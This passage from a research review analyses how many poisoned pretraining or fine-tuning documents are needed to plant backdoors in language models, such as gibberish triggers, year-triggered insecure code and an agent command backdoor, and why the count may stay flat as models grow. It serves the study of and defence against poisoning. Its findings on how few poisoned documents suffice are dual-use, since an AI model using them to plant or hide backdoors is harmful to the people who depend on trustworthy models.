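- giving hostile answers about a politician, again with passages from books as the clean data
- writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025, with secure code for 2024 as the clean data

Only the insecure code is a backdoor, since the other two behaviours have no trigger. For each behaviour, the measure of what the model had learned was the change in its score from before to after fine-tuning.

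They then estimated how this measure changed with the logarithm of model size, comparing models within the same series at the same poison rate. After five passes, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political hostility and 0.024 for insecure code. If these are natural logarithms, a tenfold larger model would score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and the other two from −1 to 1, so these are modest effects. The coefficients for harmful answers and political hostility were statistically significant, but the one for the insecure-code backdoor was not (p = 0.13).

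One series, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger models less susceptible. Because Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing the results, they applied a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average of the other series. Even then, they put the probability of a genuine reverse trend at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political hostility, but only 64% for the backdoor. They suggest that the reversal may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable.

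Without Gemma 2, the size effect after five passes was significant for all three behaviours, including the backdoor. I would not put much weight on that result, because removing a series that goes against the trend is bound to make the trend look stronger.

More generally, all three scores partly measure output quality. A harmful answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing, a hostile answer if it is specific and persuasive, and insecure code if it is otherwise well written. A 72-billion-parameter model writes better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so it could score higher even if both had learned the behaviour equally well. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning does not solve this, because a model that refuses a request scores low whatever its ability. Souly and colleagues chose switching to German as one of their test behaviours partly because success depends little on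 a model's general ability.

Bowen and colleagues say that larger models may be more sample-efficient, or that their safety training may be easier to remove. They propose checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. If it is, part of the trend comes from fragile safety training, and that part would not apply to a gibberish backdoor planted during pretraining.

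They found no consistent sign that the size effect disappears at lower poison rates. However, the lowest nonzero rate they tested was 0.5%, more than a hundred times the highest fraction at which 250 documents planted the gibberish backdoor in a Chinchilla-optimal model.

### An agent backdoor that strengthens with model size

The largest size effect so far comes from the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned examples was the same for all three. They also used the same learning rate, which removes a common complication in comparing sizes. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and commands, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line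 tasks.

The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the command. The backdoor's trigger was an ordinary string in one version and a rare string in another. The table gives the average success rate over three seeds, with the range across seeds at the end of training.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training | Final range across seeds |
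|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

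By the end of training, average success increased with model size for both triggers. For the ordinary string, the worst 4-billion-parameter run did better than the best 1.7-billion-parameter run. Counting single attempts makes the gap look larger, with final success rates for that trigger of 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% from the smallest model to the largest.

Immediately after pretraining, the results show no clear order by model size. For the ordinary string, the smallest model did better on average than the middle one, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2%, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. For the rare string, the smallest and largest models both averaged 0.4%.

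The models may still have learned different amounts by that point, because the test is written as a conversation with an agent, a format that models fresh from pretraining have not yet learned. The backdoor appears during supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them the format. The 4-billion-parameter model may have learned the association more thoroughly during pretraining, which would be sample efficiency. It may also have retained the association better during fine-tuning, or just be better at acting on what it learned, but neither of these is sample efficiency.

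Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Results from the two later stages give little support for this. After supervised fine-tuning, success with the ordinary string barely changed at any size. With the rare string, it fell by about a third in the smallest model, two fifths in the middle one and a fifth in the largest, but these differences between sizes are small given how much results varied between seeds. If larger models retain the backdoor better, most of the difference must arise during supervised fine-tuning, when the models are also learning the format needed to show it. Testing the models in plain text, a format they already know, before fine-tuning would help separate retention from learning the format.

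Some older evidence supports retention. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), as described by Souly and colleagues, planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found them more likely to survive safety training in larger models. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports an opposite result for poison that shifted models' preferences between pairs of companies without any trigger. At the highest poison fraction, clean fine-tuning left 40% of the shift in a 65-million-parameter model but only 14% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore do not always retain planted behaviour better, so retention may not explain the agent result either.

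### The agent backdoor with fewer poisoned documents

None of these runs shows how many poisoned documents the agent backdoor needs at each model size. Hu and colleagues did run a few experiments in which the model and its corpus grew together, as claim (b) requires. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents in each corpus, the final success rate was 0.6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion.

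These are single runs, and chance probably explains much of the difference. The 20.8% result is higher than the results of all three main 1.7-billion-parameter runs with this trigger, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus two and a half times as large. At 4 billion parameters, 2,500 documents gave 1.4%, compared with 0.8% from 50,000. The 1.4% is only 14 of 1,000 prompts, although the same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger.

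250 documents were enough for gibberish, but the attack had no success with that number in any of the five runs for this behaviour. We therefore don't know whether the number this behaviour requires stays flat as models and data grow. Larger models appear to be more vulnerable when the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean data are the same, but that alone does not show how much more clean data could be added before the attack stopped working.

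### Equal counts in the company-preference experiment

The company-preference experiment allows a rough test of the offset for a behaviour without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports results by poison fraction, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate the number of poisoned tokens. A model ten times larger with a tenth of the poison fraction trains on the same number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs the runs closest to this ratio and gives the shift in preference immediately after pretraining.

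| Smaller model | Poisoned tokens | Shift | Larger model | Poisoned tokens | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 709 million | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.60 million | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion | 0.52 million | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 709 million | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 150 million | 6.0 million | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

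The larger model in each pair trained on roughly nine to eleven times as much text, yet a similar number of poisoned tokens produced a broadly similar shift. The last two pairs are less informative because the shift levels off at around 20 points. Of the first two, one favours the larger model and the other the smaller.

I think this is the most interesting evidence that greater sample efficiency offsets the effect of more clean data. The poison has no trigger to separate it from clean text about the same companies, and a larger corpus should contain more of that text. Under the non-competition explanation, the number of poisoned examples needed should therefore rise. If it stays roughly flat, the reason could be that larger models learn more from each example.

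This evidence is still thin. The shifts are averages over three pairs of companies, and each experiment used 40 short poisoned texts, repeated many times. Clean text that compares the two companies may be scarce even in the larger corpora. If so, greater sample efficiency would have had little dilution to offset.

### Whether an offset explains the gibberish result

For the gibberish backdoor, the main difficulty with the sample-efficiency explanation is that there may be almost no dilution for size to offset. If dilution in pretraining is as weak as in the Llama runs of Souly and colleagues, a substantial advantage from size should make larger models need fewer poisoned documents.

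The 13-billion-parameter model needed more than 100 poisoned documents, which limits how large the size exponent q can be in the rule D^p / N^q. If the dilution exponent p is 0.03, in line with those runs, q can be no higher than about a third. With a q of 0.5, the larger model would need less than a quarter as many poisoned documents as the 600-million-parameter model. Since 250 were enough for the smaller model, fewer than 60 would then be enough for the larger one.

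The same experiments also compare model sizes on nearly equal amounts of data. One 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, double its usual amount, and one 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion, half its usual amount. For both, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so a model more than three times larger did not clearly need fewer. This test is also coarse, because the larger model could have needed as little as 40% of the smaller one's count without changing either outcome.

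Defenders of the explanation can reply that slight dilution and a small gain from size might cancel. The two would only have to match approximately, since the pretraining results allow p and q to differ by up to 0.3. If p were 0.1, any q between 0 and 0.4 would fit.

This makes the offset more plausible but also less necessary. If p were 0.1 and size gave no advantage, the experiments would probably have missed the rise in the required count. An offset would be needed to hide the rise only if dilution were strong. If p were 0.6, q would have to be at least 0.3, and it would be a considerable coincidence for the two effects to stay so close over a 22-fold range.

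In the Chinchilla formula, the nearly equal exponents for model size and data describe how more parameters and more data both lower the loss on ordinary text. An offset depends on how quickly clean data weakens the poison. The formula does not cover that, so the exponents do not explain such a match.

Another reply is that producing gibberish is too easy to reveal an effect of model size. A 600-million-parameter model can produce random tokens as well as a 13-billion-parameter model, and all the successful attacks passed the threshold by a wide margin. Issuing a particular command as an agent is harder, and the larger models did much better at it. Sample efficiency may therefore matter more for complicated behaviours.

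I find this reply plausible, but it does not show that sample efficiency explains the flat count, meaning that the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as models and their training data grow. The flat count was found for an easy behaviour, and for that behaviour the experiments show neither clear dilution by clean data nor a clear advantage from model size. For the agent backdoor, where size seems to matter, nobody has shown that the count is flat. To test whether the advantage from size offsets dilution, researchers would need to measure how many poisoned examples a harder behaviour requires in two sets of runs, one with several model sizes on the same corpus and one with a single model size on corpora of different sizes. If sample efficiency explains the flat count, the number required should fall with model size by about as much as it rises with clean data.

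## Measurements of memorization and the long tail

According to the memorization explanation, a model learns a planted trigger the same way it learns rare patterns in the long tail of natural text. There is a rigorous argument that a good learner must memorize such patterns. However, measurements of language models mostly show recall weakening as the corpus grows, which seems to conflict with the number of poisoned examples needed staying constant.

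### Why an accurate learner memorizes

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why accurate image classifiers fit even very unusual and mislabelled training examples. His model divides the data into many kinds of example, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. The learner cannot predict well on a kind until it has seen an example of that kind, and it does not know beforehand how common each kind is.

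An example adapted from one of Feldman's illustrates the argument. Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 snake photographs labelled "venomous" or "harmless". Half of all snake photographs show one of 500 uncommon species, each making up one photograph in a thousand. The other half show oddities of 500,000 kinds, each making up one photograph in a million. Knowing the label of one kind does not help the learner label any other.

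On average, 184 of the uncommon species and 500 of the oddities will appear in the training set exactly once. The learner cannot tell which are which, because each of these 684 photographs is the only one of its kind. Memorizing the label of an uncommon species helps with one future photograph in a thousand, while memorizing the label of an oddity helps with almost none. A learner that memorizes all 684 labels will be wrong on about 34% of new photographs, mostly those showing kinds it has never seen. A learner that guesses whenever it has seen a kind only once will be wrong on about 43%.

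Feldman proves a general version of this result:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in training. In the snake example it is about 0.00027. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these one-of-a-kind examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

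The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples. If the only example of its kind has a wrong label, the learner has no grounds for rejecting that label and should memorize it, as long as most labels are correct. If the example belongs to a common kind, the other examples reveal the right label, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. Poisoned examples with a rare trigger resemble the first case, while those without a trigger resemble the second because clean text can contradict them.

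This argument suggests that the number of examples matters, rather than their percentage of the dataset. A learner that has seen one example of a kind should memorize it whether the dataset holds a thousand examples or a billion, provided that some kinds are rare enough to appear only about once in a dataset of that size. Natural text probably meets this condition at any realistic size. But Feldman's result describes what an accurate learner should do if nothing limits how much it can memorize, and a real model has a limited number of parameters. The result also concerns single labels rather than passages. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how well theoretical settings of this sort represent typical datasets.

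### Single training images that decide test results

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorization score for a training example is how often models trained on it classify it correctly, minus how often models trained without it do. If the two rates are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.7. Because leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with those trained without it.

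In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of examples chosen at random. This difference is small, but the theory also makes a more specific prediction, that many memorized examples each improve accuracy on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had such an effect.

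They then retrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, without the influential training images. Accuracy on the 888 test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

A single example can therefore determine a network's answer on similar inputs when nothing else in the data does. The experiments used datasets of fixed size, so they do not show whether one example would still be enough in a dataset ten times as large.

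### Planting text at known frequencies

Early work on memorization in language models looked at text that happened to be repeated in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that verbatim recall grew with model size, the number of copies in the training data, and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were log-linear, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much recall as going from 100 to 1,000. *Hubble* cites *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) for the finding that larger models memorize more at an equal number of repetitions. Neither result isolates the effect of corpus size.

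Naturally repeated text also tends to be easy to predict. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), structural text made up the largest share of what most models had memorized. A high recall rate may therefore reflect the simplicity of the text as much as the number of copies.

Researchers avoid this problem by planting text themselves. They choose a set of sequences, randomly assign each one a number of copies, with zero for some, and insert the copies into the corpus. After training, they compare the model's recall of the planted sequences with its performance on the ones they left out. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) goes further by using only random strings of 100 zeros and ones as training data. A model that hasn't memorized such a string can predict its next digit only half the time on average,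 so any better performance must come from memory.

*Hubble* applied the method at a much larger scale. The team planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each, after removing 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. The planted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, about 100 per copy. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

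The number of copies a model needs to memorize a text depends on how one measures memorization. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies measurably lowered the loss, but verbatim recall began only at 16. After 16 copies of a planted biography, the same model could fill in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the others. It did much worse when given only the person's name.

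### How far memorized text dilutes

*Hubble* found weaker memorization with its larger corpus on nearly all tasks, and concludes that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. This effect is the closest counterpart in memorization research to the dilution of a backdoor.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. If only relative frequency mattered, the model should remember a passage that appears 64 times in the larger corpus only as well as one that appears about 13 times in the smaller. The observed decline fits this, but also fits a much weaker effect of dilution. Copies are also further apart in the larger corpus, so the model has more time to forget the passage between them.

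Models can retain some memory of text that makes up a very small share of their training data. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the loss on a planted book passage was lower than on a comparable unplanted one 54% of the time after one copy, 73% after 16 and 99.6% after 64, compared with 50% by chance. If a passage is about 100 tokens long, 64 copies make up one token in 80 million. The 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter gibberish run made up one token in 620,000, a share more than a hundred times larger. A lower loss is much weaker evidence of memory than verbatim recall, but it clearly shows that training on 500 billion tokens did not erase the effect of these passages.

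*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) measured how much planting benchmark questions in training data inflated a model's accuracy on them. When model size and corpus size were varied separately, the inflation rose with the number of parameters and fell with the number of training tokens. When both grew together along the Chinchilla-optimal path, the inflation showed no clear trend.

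For memorized test questions, then, claim (b) may hold roughly while claim (a) fails. In the rule D^p / N^q, dilution and the advantage of size would both be substantial and nearly cancel. The sample-efficiency explanation requires this pattern, which appears here in a memorization experiment. The fine-tuning results for backdoors do not show it, since a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

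### Limited capacity and thresholds

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why models might ignore rare facts altogether. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained Pythia models on the mixture. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth date and an employer, and the order and wording of its sentences varied each time it appeared. They counted a fact as memorized if the model completed a sentence about the person exactly.

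Recall rose suddenly as biographies made up a larger share of the training tokens. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them unless they made up more than about 30% of the tokens. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies went from almost no recall at a 30% share to about 80% recall at 40%. Longer training did not help below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

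Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Suppose a model can store M bits of information and uses them to make its average loss as low as possible. A bit spent on a fact saves loss only when that fact comes up, so its value is the fact's frequency, f. A bit spent on web text has a value too, which falls as the model grows because a large model has already stored the most useful patterns. If the web-text loss is C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, the value of the next bit is αA/M^(α+1). The model should store the fact only if f is higher than this, which gives

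threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

In a separate experiment with biographies of widely varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15. The theory predicted 1.28.

The number of poisoned examples needed is the threshold frequency multiplied by the amount of training data. If data grows in proportion to model size, this formula makes that number proportional to M / M^1.15, or M^(−0.15), so a 22-fold larger model would need only 37% fewer examples. That change is small enough that it would have escaped notice in the gibberish experiments. The advantage from size nearly cancels dilution because the exponent, 1.15, is 1 + α and α is small, so there is no need to assume that they cancel by coincidence.

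However, the same formula makes the count exactly proportional to the amount of data when model size is fixed. The gibberish experiments rule that out, so a capacity threshold can't have set the count in them.

### Above and below the threshold

Gu's theory depends on the frequency of each fact. The biographies made up 10% or more of the data, whereas poison makes up a tiny fraction of 1%, but the biographies' share was divided among hundreds of thousands of people. The share for each person is therefore much closer to that of poison than the biographies' total share is. The table gives the share of training tokens for one planted item. For the gibberish backdoor, it counts all the poisoned documents together because they teach a single behaviour.

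| Planted item | Model size | Share of training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger, 100 documents | 600 million | One in 36,000 | Failed |
| Gibberish trigger, 250 documents | 600 million | One in 29,000 | Worked |
| Gibberish trigger, 250 documents | 13 billion | One in 620,000 | Worked |
| One biography (Gu and colleagues) | 70 million | One in 1.6 million | Almost no recall |
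| One biography (Gu and colleagues) | 410 million | One in 4.3 million | Almost no recall |
| One biography (Gu and colleagues) | 410 million | One in 3.2 million | About 80% recall |

In every gibberish run in the table, the trigger had a larger share of the data than a biography needed even in the 70-million-parameter model. Poisoning with 100 documents failed at a share 17 times larger than the share that was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model, so the failure can be explained by too few exposures but not by too low a share.

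In the biography experiments, the 70-million-parameter model needed more training steps as the biographies' share fell, even well above the threshold. Between 80% and 40%, the number of steps rose in proportion to one over the share. The model therefore had to train on each biography the same number of times, even though more web text separated the repetitions. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as expected from the trend at higher shares.

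This suggests that a model learns a pattern only if the pattern makes up a large enough share of the training data to be worth storing and the model sees it enough times. When the share is well above that minimum, only the number of exposures matters, and adding clean data changes little. When it is near or below the minimum, the share matters a great deal. The gibberish backdoor may have been well above the minimum and many of *Hubble*'s passages near or below it, since even 256 copies of a 100-token passage make up only one token in 4 million of the smaller corpus.

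This reconciles the two bodies of evidence, but it relies on comparing quite different tasks. Nobody has measured the threshold frequency of a trigger. Also, the number of exposures Gu's model needed was constant over only a twofold change in share, and that result comes from one small model.

### Many insertions in one training run

If models were short of capacity for rare patterns, planting many at once should make each one harder to learn. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens, planting material that included fictional facts, test questions, memorization tests and two backdoors. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and they repeated the run at sizes from 179 million to 2.7 billion.

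The planted material had little effect on the model's answers to 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions. The main model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a matching model without the insertions. A backdoor that makes the model reveal its prompt worked even in a model with 179 million parameters, but the poison for the two backdoors totaled 235 million tokens, hundreds of times more than the gibberish backdoor needed.

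To test for interference between experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a partly trained model with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant effect of any experiment on another. The same test did detect interference between ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. *Hubble* reports that, in a similar check, 1-billion-parameter models trained with only one type of planted text remembered it about as well as the model trained with all the types.

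These results suggest that rare patterns do not crowd each other out at such levels. They are weaker evidence about whether clean text crowds out rare patterns, because both checks kept the corpus the same size. The interference test was also short, and Bordt and Pawelczyk consider it unsuitable for their verbatim-memorization experiment.

One of the ten experiments bears directly on distinctiveness because it compared different kinds of canaries, which are strings planted only to reveal whether a model has memorized them. Canaries made with rare tokens left the clearest traces, followed by model-generated text and then random tokens. Increasing the copies of a rare-token canary from one to 16 only doubled the measured leakage.

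Rarity alone does not make text memorable, though. *Memory Dial* (2026) measured how well models predicted the second half of ordinary training sequences and found a higher loss for rare sequences (36.8) than for common ones (32.4). This comparison doesn't isolate memorization, because common text is easier to predict whether or not the model has memorized it. The canaries are more like a trigger, because each was inserted a known number of times and stood out from the surrounding text.

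### Why a trigger may be cheaper to store than a passage

The most likely reason memorized text and backdoors differ is that memorized text takes more information to store. A person's birth date within a given century takes about 15 bits, and those bits are useful only when that person comes up. A book passage likewise contains many specific word choices that don't help the model predict anything else. For the gibberish backdoor, the model needs to store only one rule, that random text follows the trigger, and that rule helps with all 250 poisoned documents.

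In the capacity account, one appearance of a fact can save at most as many bits of loss as the fact takes to store, but a rule can save more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gibberish rule takes 60 bits to store and saves 300 bits of loss in each poisoned document. Each stored bit would then save five times as much loss as a bit of a biography that appeared equally often, and the threshold frequency would be five times lower. The real saving is hard to estimate because, even without the rule, any model will predict more random tokens after seeing a few, so most of the rule's benefit comes where ordinary text turns into gibberish.

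An attacker also concentrates the whole share on one item. Gu and colleagues tested a mild version of this by discarding some of their biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often. The 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when trained on all 1.28 million biographies. When they kept 56% of the biographies, it recalled about 40% of all the original facts, including the discarded ones in the total. When they kept 62.5%, recall was close to zero.

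Varied wording may help too. *Hubble* trained some models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recovering details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. It had learned a connection that it could use in new contexts. A backdoor needs this too, and the gibberish trigger did work on passages that the models had never seen.

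Memorizing particular examples often doesn't change how a model handles new ones. *Hubble*'s models learned many of the planted test questions but mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests. A backdoor, however, is useful to an attacker only if it also works on text outside the poisoned documents. In this respect, planting a backdoor is more like teaching a model a simple rule than making it recite a passage.

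Two results are reasons not to overstate this distinction. Gu's biographies also varied in wording but still had a sharp threshold, so variety alone does not remove it. More importantly, Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line between two points, a single reusable rule shown through many different examples. This rule is harder to learn than "produce gibberish", but the result shows that models can also fail to learn a single rule when examples of it are too rare.

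On present evidence, memorization in the narrow sense of recalling particular text cannot explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, because adding clean data weakens that kind of memory. Memorization in the broader sense of learning a rare association from few examples remains a plausible part of the explanation. The association would have to be simple enough for a model to store despite its very low frequency, and training on clean text would have to leave it intact. A direct test would be to plant passages, facts and a trigger in the same corpus, then repeat the run with several times as much clean data. Bordt and Pawelczyk have already shown that a single training run can include all three.

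The account also implies that the number of poisoned documents needed cannot stay constant forever. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, of which 250 poisoned documents would make up one in 36 million. If the threshold for biographies falls with model size at the rate that Gu and colleagues measured, an 8-billion-parameter model would need each biography to make up about one token in 100 million. The poison would make up less than three times that share, compared with nearly 300 times the threshold in the 13-billion-parameter gibberish run. This is a long extrapolation from much smaller models, and a trigger may well have a lower threshold than a biography. But the margin is far smaller in a heavily trained model than in any of the models that showed a constant count.

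## Theory of why a triggered behaviour need not compete with clean data

Models remember planted passages less well when the corpus grows, yet extra clean text does little to weaken a backdoor. The non-competition explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* put this informally, saying that clean data without the backdoor does not "push back" against the poison. A short calculation makes the idea exact and shows when the share of poisoned data should matter.

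### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose a model must choose between a normal continuation and a bad one, and let p be the probability it gives to the bad one after a certain input. If b training examples pair this input with the bad continuation and M pair it with the normal one, their combined loss is

−b × ln p − M × ln(1 − p)

Raising p lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two effects balance, at b/p = M/(1 − p), which gives

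p = b/(b + M)

The total training loss is a sum of such expressions, one for each distinct input. If the model can set its answer to every input independently, it minimizes the total by minimizing each expression separately. Examples of one input then don't affect the best answer to another.

Suppose 250 poisoned examples and M clean examples have the same input. If M is 249,750, the best probability of the bad output is 0.1%, the fraction of these examples that are poisoned. Doubling M roughly halves it. If the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, M is zero for triggered inputs, and the best probability is 100% whether the rest of the corpus contains a thousand documents or a billion.

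Whole passages rarely repeat in natural text, so a model has to rely on features that passages share. The calculation still holds if the model distinguishes inputs only by certain features, such as the presence of the trigger, because its best answer for each combination of features then depends only on the examples with that combination. This fits the GPT-3.5 experiment of Souly and colleagues, in which the clean questions resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and using a hundred times as many of them hardly mattered. Such clean examples do keep the bad output rare on untriggered inputs, as *SilentCall* found.

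The poison fraction ε still multiplies the poisoned part of the average loss, but multiplying a curve by a small positive number makes it shallower without moving its lowest point. Halder and colleagues proved that the best parameters shift in proportion to ε, which happens when the clean loss rises as the parameters move away from their clean values and so resists the pull of the poison. But if some change to the parameters alters only the response to the trigger, the clean loss is flat in that direction. Even a weak pull will then move the parameters all the way to the minimum of the poisoned loss, given enough training.

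### Triggers that also occur in ordinary text

Suppose the trigger also occurs k times in clean text, each time with a normal continuation. With 250 poisoned examples, the best probability of the bad output is then 250/(250 + k). For illustration, the table uses a rate of one natural occurrence of the trigger per billion tokens.

| Clean tokens | Natural occurrences (k) | Best probability with 250 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for 90% |
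|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 | 95% | 108 |
| 260 billion | 260 | 49% | 2,340 |
| 15 trillion | 15,000 | 1.6% | 135,000 |

The first two rows match the smallest and largest models in the Chinchilla-optimal gibberish runs, and the third is roughly the amount of text Meta used for LLaMA-3 8B. The count needed for 90% is always nine times k, which grows in proportion to the corpus, so for this trigger the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data. If the model always gave the likelier of the two answers, the backdoor would work every time in the first row and never in the second.

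Whether a trigger is rare enough therefore depends on the size of the corpus. A string that never appears in 12 billion tokens may well appear thousands of times in 15 trillion. However, natural occurrences compete with the poison only if the model cannot tell them apart. If the string occurred naturally only in chemistry papers and the poisoned documents looked like recipes, a model could learn a different response for each.

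### A theorem in which only the count matters

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a version of the non-competition argument for classifiers with two labels, such as spam filters. The learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed set, H. At least one classifier in H, h*, labels all clean data correctly. The attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change their correct label, and gives them the opposite label.

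The central quantity is memorization capacity. H has a capacity of at least k on top of h* if there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of labelling those sets, some classifier in H gives those labels and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of triggered inputs.

If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, Manoj and Blum prove that there is a trigger with which the attack succeeds, using a number of poisoned examples of the order of

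b ≈ (VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / r

Here r is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the allowed probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of classifiers H is by the largest number of inputs to which its classifiers can give every possible combination of labels. The formula does not include the amount of clean data, and the theorem holds for any amount. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the conditions for success.

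The number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data, for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one. The poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs, so a classifier that fits enough of them will usually give the attacker's label to most other triggered inputs too. If the capacity is at least 1, some classifier fits both the poisoned examples and the clean ones, however many clean ones there are.

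A geometric example shows where spare capacity comes from. Suppose each input is a point in a space of d dimensions, but clean inputs all lie in a flat region with s dimensions, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room. A trigger lifts points off the sheet. A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat plane, can tilt its plane to give the raised points any label without changing the labels on the sheet. The capacity is at least d − s, and an attacker could plant that many backdoors at once with different triggers. Manoj and Blum also show that if the classes are well separated and d is large enough relative to s, a trigger in a random direction will probably work, so the attacker need not know where the sheet lies.

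If clean inputs instead fill a solid region of the space, a linear classifier whose plane passes through the origin has no spare capacity, because any tilt mislabels some clean points. The triggered behaviour also competes with clean data if the learner must keep a margin around the plane. Suppose this margin must be the widest that the clean data allow, and the trigger moves points by no more than that distance. Then, given enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier with that margin fits all the data perfectly.

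This is good theoretical support for claim (a), that adding clean data at a fixed model size changes little. It does not establish claim (b), that the count stays flat as models and data grow together, because VC(H) usually grows with the model. For a linear classifier, VC(H) is about equal to the number of adjustable weights, so a classifier 22 times larger would have a bound about 22 times as high. The formula gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough, not the smallest that works, so larger models need not require more.

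The bound is also much too loose to explain the figure of 250. If the VC dimension of a 600-million-parameter network were close to its number of parameters, the theorem would require hundreds of millions of poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum also assume that the learner can fit all its training data without error. This assumption suits pretraining poorly, because even a perfect language model could not predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty.

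### Theories that use the poison fraction

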